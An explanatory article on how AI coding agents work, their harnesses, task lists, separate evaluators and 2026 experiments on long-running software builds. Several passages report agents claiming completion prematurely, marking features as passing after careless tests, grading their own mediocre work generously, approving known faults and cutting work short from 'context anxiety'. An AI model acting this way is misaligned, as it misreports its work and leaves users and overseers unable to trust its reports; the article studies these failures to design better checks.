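# How far AI coding agents can develop software on their own

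## How a coding agent works, and what a task list and tests add

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes other software, with a language model choosing each action. The model, which is the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text. When it writes a command, such as one that opens a file or starts a program, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin all work this way.

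*ReAct* (2022) set out the basic pattern, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Formally, it takes the set of actions open to the agent, $A$, and enlarges it to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so that writing down a thought counts as one more action. *SWE-agent* (2024) brought the pattern to software projects, with commands for searching, editing and testing code that suited a model better than a programmer's own tools did. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, GPT-4 without such an interface solved about 1.7% of the tasks and SWE-agent about 12.5%, according to Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and by mid-2026 the best agents solved more than 80%. (Some of the later scores come from a subset of tasks with checked solutions, so the figures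 don't form one clean series.)

Agents of late 2026 routinely take a bug report or feature request, change the code across many files, run the tests and fix what fails, all without further direction. The newest products run several agents at once. In *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, Shao (2026) describes products that manage teams of coding agents, including Cognition's, which manages them on projects that last days or weeks.

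### The agent cycle

Software begins as text. Programmers write instructions in files of source code, and a project's files together form its codebase, which sits in a folder that programmers call a repository. A coding agent works on these files through a cycle that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for Codex and Anthropic describes in nearly the same terms for Claude Code:

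1. A person types a request. The surrounding software places it in a longer text, the prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer: read a file, edit a file, run a command.
2. The model receives the prompt and generates a reply. The reply is either a message for the person or a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and says what to do with it.
3. If the reply contains a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out. The model itself never touches the computer.
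4. The output of the tool goes onto the end of the prompt, and the model receives the whole text again, now longer.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a reply with no tool call in it. Then the cycle stops.

The harness is every part of a coding agent except the model: the prompts, the tools, the permission checks and the rule for stopping or starting again. It can block a command before it runs, and the model then receives the refusal instead of a result.

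The stopping rule in step 5 is weak because the cycle ends when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the work is finished. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, lists premature claims of completion among the standard failures of long runs. Users can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but this only prevents endless runs. Claude Code's `/goal` command addresses early stops. As Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains, the user states a condition, and a second model checks it each time the agent is about to finish. If the condition isn't met, the agent goes back to work until it is or the turns run out. This works best with conditions that require no judgement, such as a number of passing tests.

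The model also keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends the entire session history in the prompt every time. The total text sent therefore grows with the square of the session's length. Bolin's team keeps the computation needed to run the model closer to proportional to that length by reusing earlier computation when the beginning of the prompt has not changed.

### A bug fix, from the failing test to the merge

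In an example from Anthropic, a person asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`, a file that handles logins. A test is a short program that runs one piece of the software and compares the result with the right answer, and a project's collection of tests is called a test suite. One of the failing tests might log in with an expired pass and fail because the software lets the visitor in when it should refuse.

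In the first turn, the model calls the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it, and the output lists three failures. In the second turn, the model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and its test file. With both files in the prompt, the model can find the mistake, which in this imagined case is a backwards date comparison. In the third turn, the model replaces the faulty line and requests another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply reports the fix in one sentence and contains no tool call, so the cycle ends.

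The failing tests showed the agent where to look, and the passing tests were evidence that the edit worked. Without tests, the agent could still have read the file and changed a line, but people could have judged whether the bug was fixed only by reading the code.

The work still has to be recorded in the project's history, which most projects keep with a version control program called git. Each entry, called a commit, stores the state of the files and a message about what changed, and anyone can later return the files to an earlier commit. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code makes the commit if the user asks for one.

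On a shared project, the commit usually goes first onto a branch, a separate line of history where one programmer or agent can work without disturbing the rest. Merging combines a branch with the main version. If two branches have changed the same lines, git reports a conflict, which a person or an agent has to settle. Before the merge, the author normally opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review. A continuous integration service runs the tests automatically on every pull request and can block those that fail. AI Engineer's *Harness engineering* points out that a team has to make passing this check a requirement if it wants to block faulty merges. Otherwise the author can ignore a failure.

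The verifier is whatever decides whether work counts as correct. In the login example, it is the test suite. It can also be an existing program whose output the new one must match, a second model, a proof checker (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof) or a person.

### When the work outlasts the context window

An agent can fix a login bug in one session but can't build a whole application in one, because every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can take into account in one call. The limit covers both the prompt and the reply, and developers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each file the agent reads and each command output uses up part of the window. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley describes having about 170,000 tokens to work with in 2025 and once getting a list of errors so long that it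 filled the window by itself. Some models now have windows of a million tokens, but Osmani notes that the quality of a model's work declines well before the window is full.

Harnesses deal with this in two ways. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, and the same agent continues. Codex and Claude Code do this automatically. The summary can drop detailed instructions from early in the session, so Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads. Osmani writes that over many rounds, the original goal becomes a summary of a summary and drifts. In a context reset, the harness ends the session and starts a fresh agent, which has only what the previous one left in files. Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers needed full resets for very long jobs because compaction was not enough.

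After a reset, the agent relies on the files to continue its work. A specification states what the software must do. A task tracker records which tasks are to be done, in progress or finished. The code, commit history and test suite show how far the work has got. Anthropic's web-app builder, for instance, keeps a list of features and a progress file for this purpose.

Huntley's "Ralph" technique, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, is the barest version of the idea. In its purest form it is one line of commands:

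`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line passes a file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to stop, and repeats this forever. Each new agent starts with the same prompt and an empty history, so the loop makes progress only because earlier agents have changed the files. Huntley's prompt tells the agent to read the specifications and a plan file, choose the most important item, search the codebase in case the item already exists, build it, run the tests for that part, update the plan and commit. He insists on one item per round because a small item leaves most of the context window free.

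Huntley published the technique in July 2025, while using it to build a new programming language, CURSED, which he launched that September. He reported that the agent's searches missed existing code, so it wrote the same thing again, and that it left placeholders instead of working code. Some mornings the codebase would not compile (turn into a runnable program), and he had to choose between returning to an earlier commit and writing new prompts to fix it. He threw the task list away many times and had the loop write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications.

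In December 2025 Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin for Claude Code. After trying it, the programmer Dex (2026) argues in *A Brief History of Ralph* that it misses the point of the technique, which is to give small pieces of work to separate, fresh context windows rather than to run forever. He also tested how much the result depends on the specification. He had one Ralph loop turn half a page of notes into specifications for a productivity tool and another loop build it, and he read neither the specifications nor the code. The tool was poor, and the specifications turned out to be far from what he wanted. One person's Saturday project is weak evidence, but the mechanism is clear enough, since a loop that measures its progress against a specification will work towards whatever the specification says.

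When several agents share a plain task list, two of them may pick the same task, or one may start a task that depends on unfinished work. Steve Yegge released a tracker called Beads for this situation in October 2025 (*Introducing Beads*, 2025). Beads stores tasks as a graph, a network whose links show which tasks have to wait for others. If the login page needs the table of users, the command `bd ready` doesn't list the page until the table is finished. An agent claims a task in a single indivisible operation, so two agents can't both take it. Beads derives task names from a hash, a scrambled code, instead of counting upward, so that agents on different branches don't both create a "task 12". It also summarizes old finished tasks to save space in the context window.

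Models' need for such help has changed. When Claude Code launched, it had a to-do list, but the model still lost track, so the harness inserted a reminder every five turns. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that the reminders became a hindrance with better models, because the model kept to the list when it should have changed it. Anthropic replaced the list with tasks that can depend on one another and that several agents can share. It has since turned the task tools off by default for its newer models, saying that they keep track of multi-step work without a written list, though it gives no measurements. This change concerns keeping track of work within a session, and an agent that starts fresh after a reset still has only the files.

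### Why long tasks fail without checks

Suppose a task takes 500 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The chance that all 500 steps are right is $0.99^{500}$, about 0.7%. If tests catch 95% of the mistakes, and the agent retries until it has fixed every mistake they catch, the share of steps left with an uncorrected mistake falls from 1% to 0.05%. The chance of success rises to $0.9995^{500}$, about 78%, even though the model is no better at any single step.

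Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same relation round to ask how long a task can be. If $p$ is the chance that a step ends correctly, the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s$ at 50% this is the counterpart, in steps, of the time horizons that the evaluation group METR reports in hours of human work. For an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step, the formula gives:

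| Share of mistakes caught and repaired | Mistakes left per step | Success over 500 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8% | 138 steps |
| 80% | 0.2% | 37% | 346 steps |
| 95% | 0.05% | 78% | 1,386 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 95% | 6,931 steps |

Tests that catch half of an agent's mistakes only double the length of task it can manage. Most of the gain comes from catching the last few percent of mistakes.

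*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes the approach to its limit by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. Without correction, a system would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of finishing a million steps without error. The method works only if, at every step, a correct answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. Few software projects are already divided into such steps, so somebody has to divide them and may do it incorrectly.

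Real projects break the assumptions behind this arithmetic, so its estimates can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It counts every uncaught mistake as fatal, but later work sometimes repairs earlier mistakes, and a program with a few bugs can still be useful. It also assumes that the error rate is constant and that mistakes are independent of each other. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

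Part of the cause was the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further the more they planted, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect. In a separate test of how many steps a model could complete in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 when reasoning this way. These figures come from 2025 models adding numbers, so they don't carry over to newer models or to programming. But the effect of planted errors suggests a second use for a context reset, which is to clear a history full of mistakes out of the prompt, although any mistakes already in the code remain.

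The assumption most likely to fail in software is that tests catch 95% of every kind of mistake, because tests catch only departures from what they check. Huntley's specification for CURSED gave one keyword two conflicting meanings, and he noticed only after a month, with much of the work wasted. An agent that follows such a specification can write code and tests that match it, so the tests pass despite the mistake. Having a second model review the code may not help either. Monperrus, who argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes, concedes that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. Suppose one of the 500 steps is a design decision with a 10% chance of being wrong, and no test checks it. The chance of success then falls from 78% to 70%, and better tests of the other 499 steps cannot raise it above 90%.

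## Anthropic's web-app builder: a feature list, a progress file and a separate tester

In 2025 Anthropic's engineers asked Claude to build a clone of claude.ai, its chat website, from little more than a one-line request. They ran the agent in a loop over many context windows, with compaction. Even Claude Opus 4.5, their best coding model at the time, did not produce an app fit for release, according to Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025).

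The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context partway through. In the next session, the agent found a half-built feature with no notes about it and spent much of its time getting the basic app to run again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot of the code existed and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as finished after testing individual functions or sending the server a request from the command line, and missed that the features failed when someone used them in a browser.

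### The feature list and the session routine

In the first session, an agent that Anthropic calls the initializer expands the request into a file of more than 200 features. Each feature is something a user can do, such as opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a reply. Every entry has a description, steps for checking it, and a field called `passes`, which starts as `false`. The file shows an agent that joins halfway through which features are still missing, so that it doesn't declare the project finished too early.

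The initializer also writes a script that starts the app, because earlier agents had wasted time working out how to run it. It creates a progress file, in which each agent notes what it did, and makes the first git commit.

Every later session follows the same routine. The agent checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file and the recent commits, and picks the most important feature that doesn't pass yet. It then launches the app and runs a basic check, which for the claude.ai clone meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If the app is broken, the agent repairs it first. Then it builds the feature, tests it, commits the code, updates the progress file and changes `passes` to `true`. Limiting each session to one feature counters the agent's habit of attempting everything at once, much like the limit of one item per round in Huntley's Ralph prompt.

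To address untested work, Anthropic gave the agent Puppeteer, a tool that lets a program control a web browser, and told it to test each feature as a human user would. The agent then found bugs that it couldn't have seen in the code. Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic but gives no figures. Claude couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts through Puppeteer, and features that relied on those alerts tended to have more bugs.

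The larger weakness is that the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Anthropic told its agents to change only the `passes` field in the list, and said in strong terms that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. It stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than ordinary text notes. But the format doesn't prevent such edits, as Prabaker and Wilson, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026). An agent could also follow these rules and still set `passes` to `true` after a careless test.

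The initializer and the later agents had the same tools and standing instructions, and differed only in their first prompt. Anthropic left open whether specialised agents, such as a dedicated tester, would do better.

### Why agents overrate their own work

In March 2026, Anthropic published a redesign by Prithvi Rajasekaran, of its Labs team, that makes the tester a separate agent. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) reports that agents asked to grade their own work praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, which has no pass-or-fail test, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

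When an agent grades its own work, its context already holds the work and the assumptions and reasoning behind it. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) argues that this is one reason its verdict is unreliable. Rajasekaran's colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave a separate critic the builder's full record. They went back to a short, structured handoff because reading the builder's reasoning can make the critic wrongly confident in the work too.

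A fresh context removes only this part of the bias. The critic is still a language model, and Rajasekaran found that it tended to be generous towards text and code from other language models. Separating the two roles makes this easier to correct, because he found it far easier to make a standalone critic sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. Prabaker and Wilson explain this by saying that people can recognise a bad meal without being able to cook a better one.

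Rajasekaran took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network is trained to produce images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. He borrowed only the division of roles, and his harness doesn't train either model.

He first tried it on web page design, with four criteria: whether a page holds together as a whole, whether it shows deliberate choices instead of stock parts, whether its spacing, colours and type are sound, and whether people can use it. He gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others and tended to produce bland pages. A generator agent built a page, and an evaluator agent opened it with the browser-control tool Playwright, scored it and wrote a critique for the next round. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. In one run, for a Dutch art museum, the generator had a polished dark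 landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a 3D gallery with doorways between the rooms.

The pages improved partly because the generator was told what good work looks like. First-round pages, made before any critique, were already better than pages made without the criteria. Scores generally rose over the rounds, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so the evaluator's scores matched his taste only roughly even though he had tuned it to that taste.

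### Planner, builder and evaluator

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a specification. He told it to be ambitious about features and to leave out technical detail, since a wrong technical decision in the specification would carry through into everything built on it. The November design ran the same risk because, according to Prabaker and Wilson, its initializer could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

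The generator then builds the app in sprints, one feature at a time. The high-level specification is too vague to test against, so before each sprint the generator and the evaluator write a "sprint contract" that defines what "done" means for that piece of work. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator objects to weak tests, missing cases or excessive scope. They exchange files until they agree, before the generator writes any code. In the project described below, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for a level editor.

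At the end of the sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running app as a user would, and also checks the server's responses and the contents of the database. It grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a minimum score, so a high score for visual design can't make up for features that don't work. If any score falls short, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong.

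The evaluator performed poorly at first. In early runs, Claude found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested only obvious actions, so it missed bugs that appeared only in unusual ones. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its prompt to correct them. After several rounds he considered the grading reasonable, although the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. For the design work, he had also given it examples with detailed scores, which made its grading drift less from one round to the next.

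Prabaker and Wilson advise developers to read the complete record of a run when doing this kind of tuning, because a summary can describe the symptom but omit the input that made the wrong action look reasonable to the model. The tuning is slow and manual, so the harness does not build applications entirely without human help. Nobody had to correct the agents during a run, but a person had spent several rounds correcting the evaluator beforehand to make it strict.

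### The game-maker comparison

In his main trial, Rajasekaran gave Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program in which users make and play retro 2D video games. The program had to include a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects) and a mode for playing the result. He ran the request twice, once with a single agent and once with the full harness. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a commentary on his article, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours, 18 times as long, and cost $200, about 22 times as much.

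The single agent's app looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. His characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to the keyboard. The code that should have connected the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing in the interface showed this.

In the harness run, the planner turned the same sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, including animation, sound and a built-in Claude assistant that could generate parts of a game. This time he could move his character and play, but the character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and one level that the assistant made had a wall too high to get past. Like the single agent's version, the app also gave no sign that users had to create sprites and characters before they could fill a level.

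Some of the evaluator's bug reports appear in an online summary that shares the article's title, *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*. In one, the code for filling a rectangle existed but nothing triggered it. In another, reordering the frames of an animation failed. The server compared each incoming address with a list of patterns in order, and an earlier pattern expected a frame number, so the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a number. The evaluator found this kind of fault by using the app. Prabaker and Wilson report that the code had passed its unit tests, which check pieces of a program separately.

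This comparison is weak evidence. It consists of one run of each kind, both judged by the man who built the harness. The runs also differed in several ways at once, since the harness had a planner, a tester, a larger specification and far more money to spend. For $200 he could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or told it to play the game it had built and fix whatever failed. He doesn't report trying either, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tester from the effect of more attempts.

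The bug reports are better evidence. Rajasekaran had told the generator to check its own work before handing over each sprint, so every real fault the evaluator found had passed the generator's self-check.

### Context anxiety and the end of the resets

Another difference between Rajasekaran's harness and its predecessor relates to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, a behaviour developers call "context anxiety".

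Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed it was near its context limit, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to stop the model from wrapping up early. Cognition also found that the model behaved normally when given a window of a million tokens but allowed to use only 200,000 of them. This suggests that the limit the model expected caused the behaviour, more than the amount of text it was handling did.

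Compaction doesn't reliably solve this, because the same agent may keep hurrying afterwards. The earlier harness therefore relied on context resets, which used extra tokens and added delay.

Rajasekaran found that the behaviour had largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so he dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the leftover resets "dead weight", and Bhat and He (2026), in *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces*, report that the resets slowed the agent down and sometimes discarded context by mistake.

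Anthropic's staff disagree about when context anxiety disappeared. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson say it occurred in Opus 4.5 and was gone in Opus 4.6, which puts the change one model later than Rajasekaran does. None of these accounts includes the share of runs that ended early with each model, which would settle the question. Prabaker and Wilson still think resets can be useful, and advise developers to test whether their own application needs them.

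### Which parts became unnecessary

Rajasekaran concludes from this experience that every part of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". If so, developers should retest each part whenever the model changes. When he first tried to simplify the harness, he cut too much at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. After that he removed one part at a time.

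By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. He removed the sprints first, and the new model built coherently for more than two hours without having its work divided into pieces. The evaluator now ran only after the build was finished, then sent its list of faults back for another round. He kept the planner, because without it the generator started coding straight from the short prompt and produced an app with fewer features.

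He tried the simplified version on a one-line request for a browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music. The run took about 4 hours and cost $124. In the first round, the evaluator praised the design but reported that several central functions appeared on screen but didn't work. For instance, users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline, and the synthesizer and drum machine had no controls. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and that users couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge.

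The finished app had a working mixer, playback controls and a view for arranging a song. Rajasekaran made a short piece with it solely by instructing its built-in agent, though he calls the app far from professional. Prabaker and Wilson say the music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that a control worked but couldn't judge the tune. The tools in the first design had similarly limited the testing of pop-up alerts.

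The table shows what became of each part.

| Part of the harness | Problem it dealt with | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model wrapped up early near its limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | The model lost coherence on long builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Grading after each sprint | Builds were at the edge of the model's ability | Moved to the end of the build |
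| Planner | The builder attempted too little | Kept |
| Separate evaluator | The builder overrated its work and left features unfinished | Kept for difficult work |
| Shared files | Agents have separate contexts | Kept |

The principle fits the resets and the sprints well, since each made up for a specific weakness and became unnecessary once it was gone. It fits the planner less well. A request for a game maker leaves many product decisions open, and even a perfect programmer would have to make them. A written specification lets a person or another agent check those decisions, which would be useful however good the builder became.

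With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran found the evaluator a needless expense on tasks that the builder handled reliably alone, but it still caught real faults on harder ones. Better models should be able to handle more tasks without an evaluator, but they also lead people to ask for more ambitious software, so it isn't clear that the evaluator will ever become unnecessary.

Anthropic's later products tend to keep the separate tester. By July 2026 the company had removed 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session, according to *Field Guide to Fable* (Shihipar, 2026). Yet Claude Code's `/goal` command still uses a separate evaluator, and so does Outcomes, a feature of Anthropic's hosted agent service. Outcomes stops when the grader passes the work or the allowed number of attempts runs out, so it doesn't guarantee a finished product. Anthropic's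 prompting guide for Fable 5, a newer model, also recommends verifiers with a fresh context, which "tend to outperform self-critique" (quoted in the newsletter kenhuangus). If only the 2025 models had overrated their own work, Anthropic would probably have dropped this advice, as it dropped the resets. But Anthropic sells the product, and the advice comes without figures.

The evidence for the harness as a whole is one developer's account of a few runs, along with talks by colleagues. He removed the sprints at the same time as the model changed and tested the new version on a different application, so the drop in cost from $200 to $124 doesn't measure what the simplification saved. Measuring how much each part contributes would require controlled comparisons with several runs of each version.

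The runs also involved only new applications. Prabaker and Wilson say that the full pattern mainly suits new projects, because the harness assumes particular tools and design choices that an existing codebase may not use. They don't name any internal Anthropic product that the harness built entirely. Their teams have adopted parts of it for work on Claude Code and for fixing bugs, where one agent writes the fix and another evaluates it.

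## Experiments that vary the project record and the requirements

Several studies from 2026 are better controlled than Rajasekaran's game-maker comparison. They keep the model fixed and change how the agent learns the requirements, what record of the project it keeps, or how long it works.

### Requirements that arrive a piece at a time

Most benchmarks give the agent a complete description of the task, which real users seldom do. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 75 tasks from three programming benchmarks in two ways. In one, the agent received all the requirements at the start. In the other, a second language model played a terse senior developer who opened with a vague request, inspected the agent's code and revealed the remaining requirements one by one. The same checks graded the final code in both cases.

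Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it received the full requirements at the start and 26.7% when it received them gradually, while its cost per attempt rose from $5.09 to $11.80. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its cost per attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84. The extra computation didn't make up for not having all the requirements at the start.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts. Roughly a third of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user had stated earlier and the agent never implemented, and another third were for technical mistakes. But about 12% were for requirements that the user had never mentioned, so the test itself caused part of the drop. Better models may narrow the gap. *SWE-Together* (2026), which rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions with real users, found that stronger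 agents generally succeed more often and need fewer corrections.

The loss seems to come largely from building while the requirements are still arriving. In *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees the whole conversation before it writes any code. One of the five tasks concerns a function that looks up stored passwords. In one version of the conversation, the user states the final rules at once. In another, the user first asks for the old behaviour, then replaces that request with the same final rules. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, agents met the final requirements 78.8% of the time with the direct version and 78.7% with the alternatives.

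Wu and colleagues emphasize a different figure. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of four equivalent versions. This is less striking than it looks, because the agent had to succeed four more times in each case. An agent that failed one run in ten by chance would fail at least one of the four 34% of the time ($1 - 0.9^4$).

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, tested much longer sessions. They divided the methods of 20 recent machine learning papers into 371 parts. Claude Code and Codex then implemented each method twice, once from the complete paper and once from a series of about 60 requests that gradually revealed the design. A language model graded every part from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful), and on a sample its grades agreed closely with those of two people.

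When requests came gradually, Claude Code's average grade fell from 3.03 to 2.72, while Codex's hardly changed (3.25 and 3.24). But both agents' final programs reused only about half as much of their earlier code. In one session, the agent correctly built a module for modelling large molecules, then assembled a final program that bypassed the module and left out one of its calculations. The pass rates of the agents' own tests had little relation to how faithful the program was.

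The two conditions differ in clarity as well as timing. The requests stated only about two thirds of the parts outright, and the agent had to infer most of the others, so some of the loss may come from vaguer information.

### Keeping a record outside the conversation

Yan, Chen and Zhang also tried a remedy, ProjectGuard, which keeps notes on the design decisions made so far and how the code is organised. Before each request, it gives the agent a short brief from these notes. On Claude Code, the average grade rose from 2.72 to 3.00, recovering 90% of the loss, and the number of fully faithful parts rose from 118 to 181. Codex had lost almost nothing on this measure and gained little, though it reused more of its earlier code.

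The requests were identical with and without ProjectGuard, so the user supplied no extra information. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a record helps an agent that would otherwise forget. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the record, because ProjectGuard also makes its own model calls to write the notes and briefs.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, record a different kind of information, which is what the agent discovers while it works. Their harness keeps four files:

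- The task state holds the starting situation and one line on the current problem and the agent's hypothesis about it.
- The event log lists edits, test results and decisions, with the reasons for them and the explanations that the agent has ruled out.
- The relation notes list other code, tests and documents that a change may affect.
- The procedure guidance lists methods that have failed. After a second failure with the same cause, the agent should check the method's output before going on, and after a third it should avoid the method.

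The agent writes these files itself, and the harness reminds it to do so after every few edits or test runs. Fixed rules then copy the latest entries into a short working brief. Because no model rewrites the history, the brief can't become the summary of a summary that Osmani warns about. Before the agent deletes a source file or changes how other code calls a function, the harness also searches the project for places that might break. If the agent seems stuck, for example because it keeps rereading one file, a fresh session reads the whole log and suggests a next step.

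Zou and colleagues compared this harness with ordinary Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both:

| Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: whole series of code reorganisations completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: follow-up changes to related code and documents correct | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench: mean score on five tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
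| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: previously passing tests broken | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE: recorded tokens per run | 24,900 | 35,300 |
| ChainSWE: time per run | 300 seconds | 383 seconds |

These gains are modest. The first pair of percentages would fit 5 and 6 out of 17 series, a difference of one series. The clearest improvement is in follow-up changes, which the relation notes and the search are meant to help with. Actual token use is somewhat higher than the table shows, because the counts leave out part of the diagnostic sessions.

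The experiment tests the files, reminders, search and diagnosis together, so it's hard to credit the record alone. In one ChainSWE example, both agents found the same fault in a database tool and made the same kind of broad repair. Claude Code ran the tests for that fault, saw them pass and stopped, though its repair had broken ten other tests. The StateHarness agent ran a wider set of tests, found that one now failed, and narrowed its repair. But the harness had told it to rerun the tests for every file it changed, and that instruction might have worked just as well without any record. In another case, the agent recorded that its program missed a target but finished anyway.

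ChainSWE also presents all the bugs in a single request, so these runs don't test the handover between sessions that Anthropic's progress file was meant to support.

More computation did not reliably produce the same gains. LongHorizon-Harness, a competing system with a manager, fresh workers and an auditor, used almost six times as many recorded tokens as StateHarness on ChainSWE. It fixed 32.5% of the bugs, fewer than Claude Code alone, and broke 47 working tests.

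### Specifications that the agent can run

A specification is usually text, which an agent can forget or misread. In *CODESPEC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe CodeSpec, which they designed for adding features to existing software. CodeSpec turns the specification into programs that check the code.

The agent first splits the request into smaller requirements. For each one, it traces the chain of functions that the feature must pass through, from the user's trigger to the visible result. It has to justify every link with something in the request and something already in the codebase. It then writes two executable specifications for the chain. The architecture specification checks that the pieces exist, connect as intended and pass data to each other. The behaviour specification checks outputs, boundary cases and changes of state. While the agent works, the harness runs both specifications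 and returns any violations, until everything passes or the budget runs out.

FeatureBench has 200 tasks, and a typical feature takes about 800 lines of code. With both systems using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CodeSpec passed 49.9% of the required tests on average and Claude Code passed 41.1%. CodeSpec cost $0.16 per task and Claude Code cost $0.10. CodeSpec fully solved only slightly more tasks, 28 against 23. On a set of 100 tasks, the much simpler mini-SWE-agent fully solved more than CodeSpec, 24 against 17, but passed a smaller share of the tests.

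Wang and colleagues also removed each specification in turn on a set of 30 tasks:

| Version | Tests passed | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither specification | 62.6% | 7 | $0.09 |
| Architecture only | 64.0% | 6 | $0.13 |
| Behaviour only | 66.6% | 7 | $0.16 |
| Both | 70.7% | 9 | $0.18 |

Each percentage has a standard deviation of five or six points, so the order of the middle rows is unreliable. The full version costs twice as much as the version without specifications, and the table doesn't show how well the cheaper version would have done with two attempts for the same money.

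The researchers also gave the agent the same kind of design as text instead of as executable checks. On short requests, this made little difference. On requests of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the agent passed 43.8% of the tests with the text and 71.8% with the checks. The groups are small, but the gap suggests that most of CodeSpec's benefit on long tasks comes from running the specification rather than from writing it.

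These checks still depend on the agent's own reading of the request. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measured how well four coding agents turn written specifications into checks on 291 tasks. The agents wrote checks that both caught a faulty program and accepted correct ones on only 45% to 63% of the tasks. Their checks missed the fault on 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%.

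Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested the value of an external check. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 series of 20 requests drawn from real project histories. Every request had a written specification and started a new conversation, with only the code carried over. The models completed 95% of the requests when given each one separately on sound code, but only 51% of the series ended with all the hidden tests passing.

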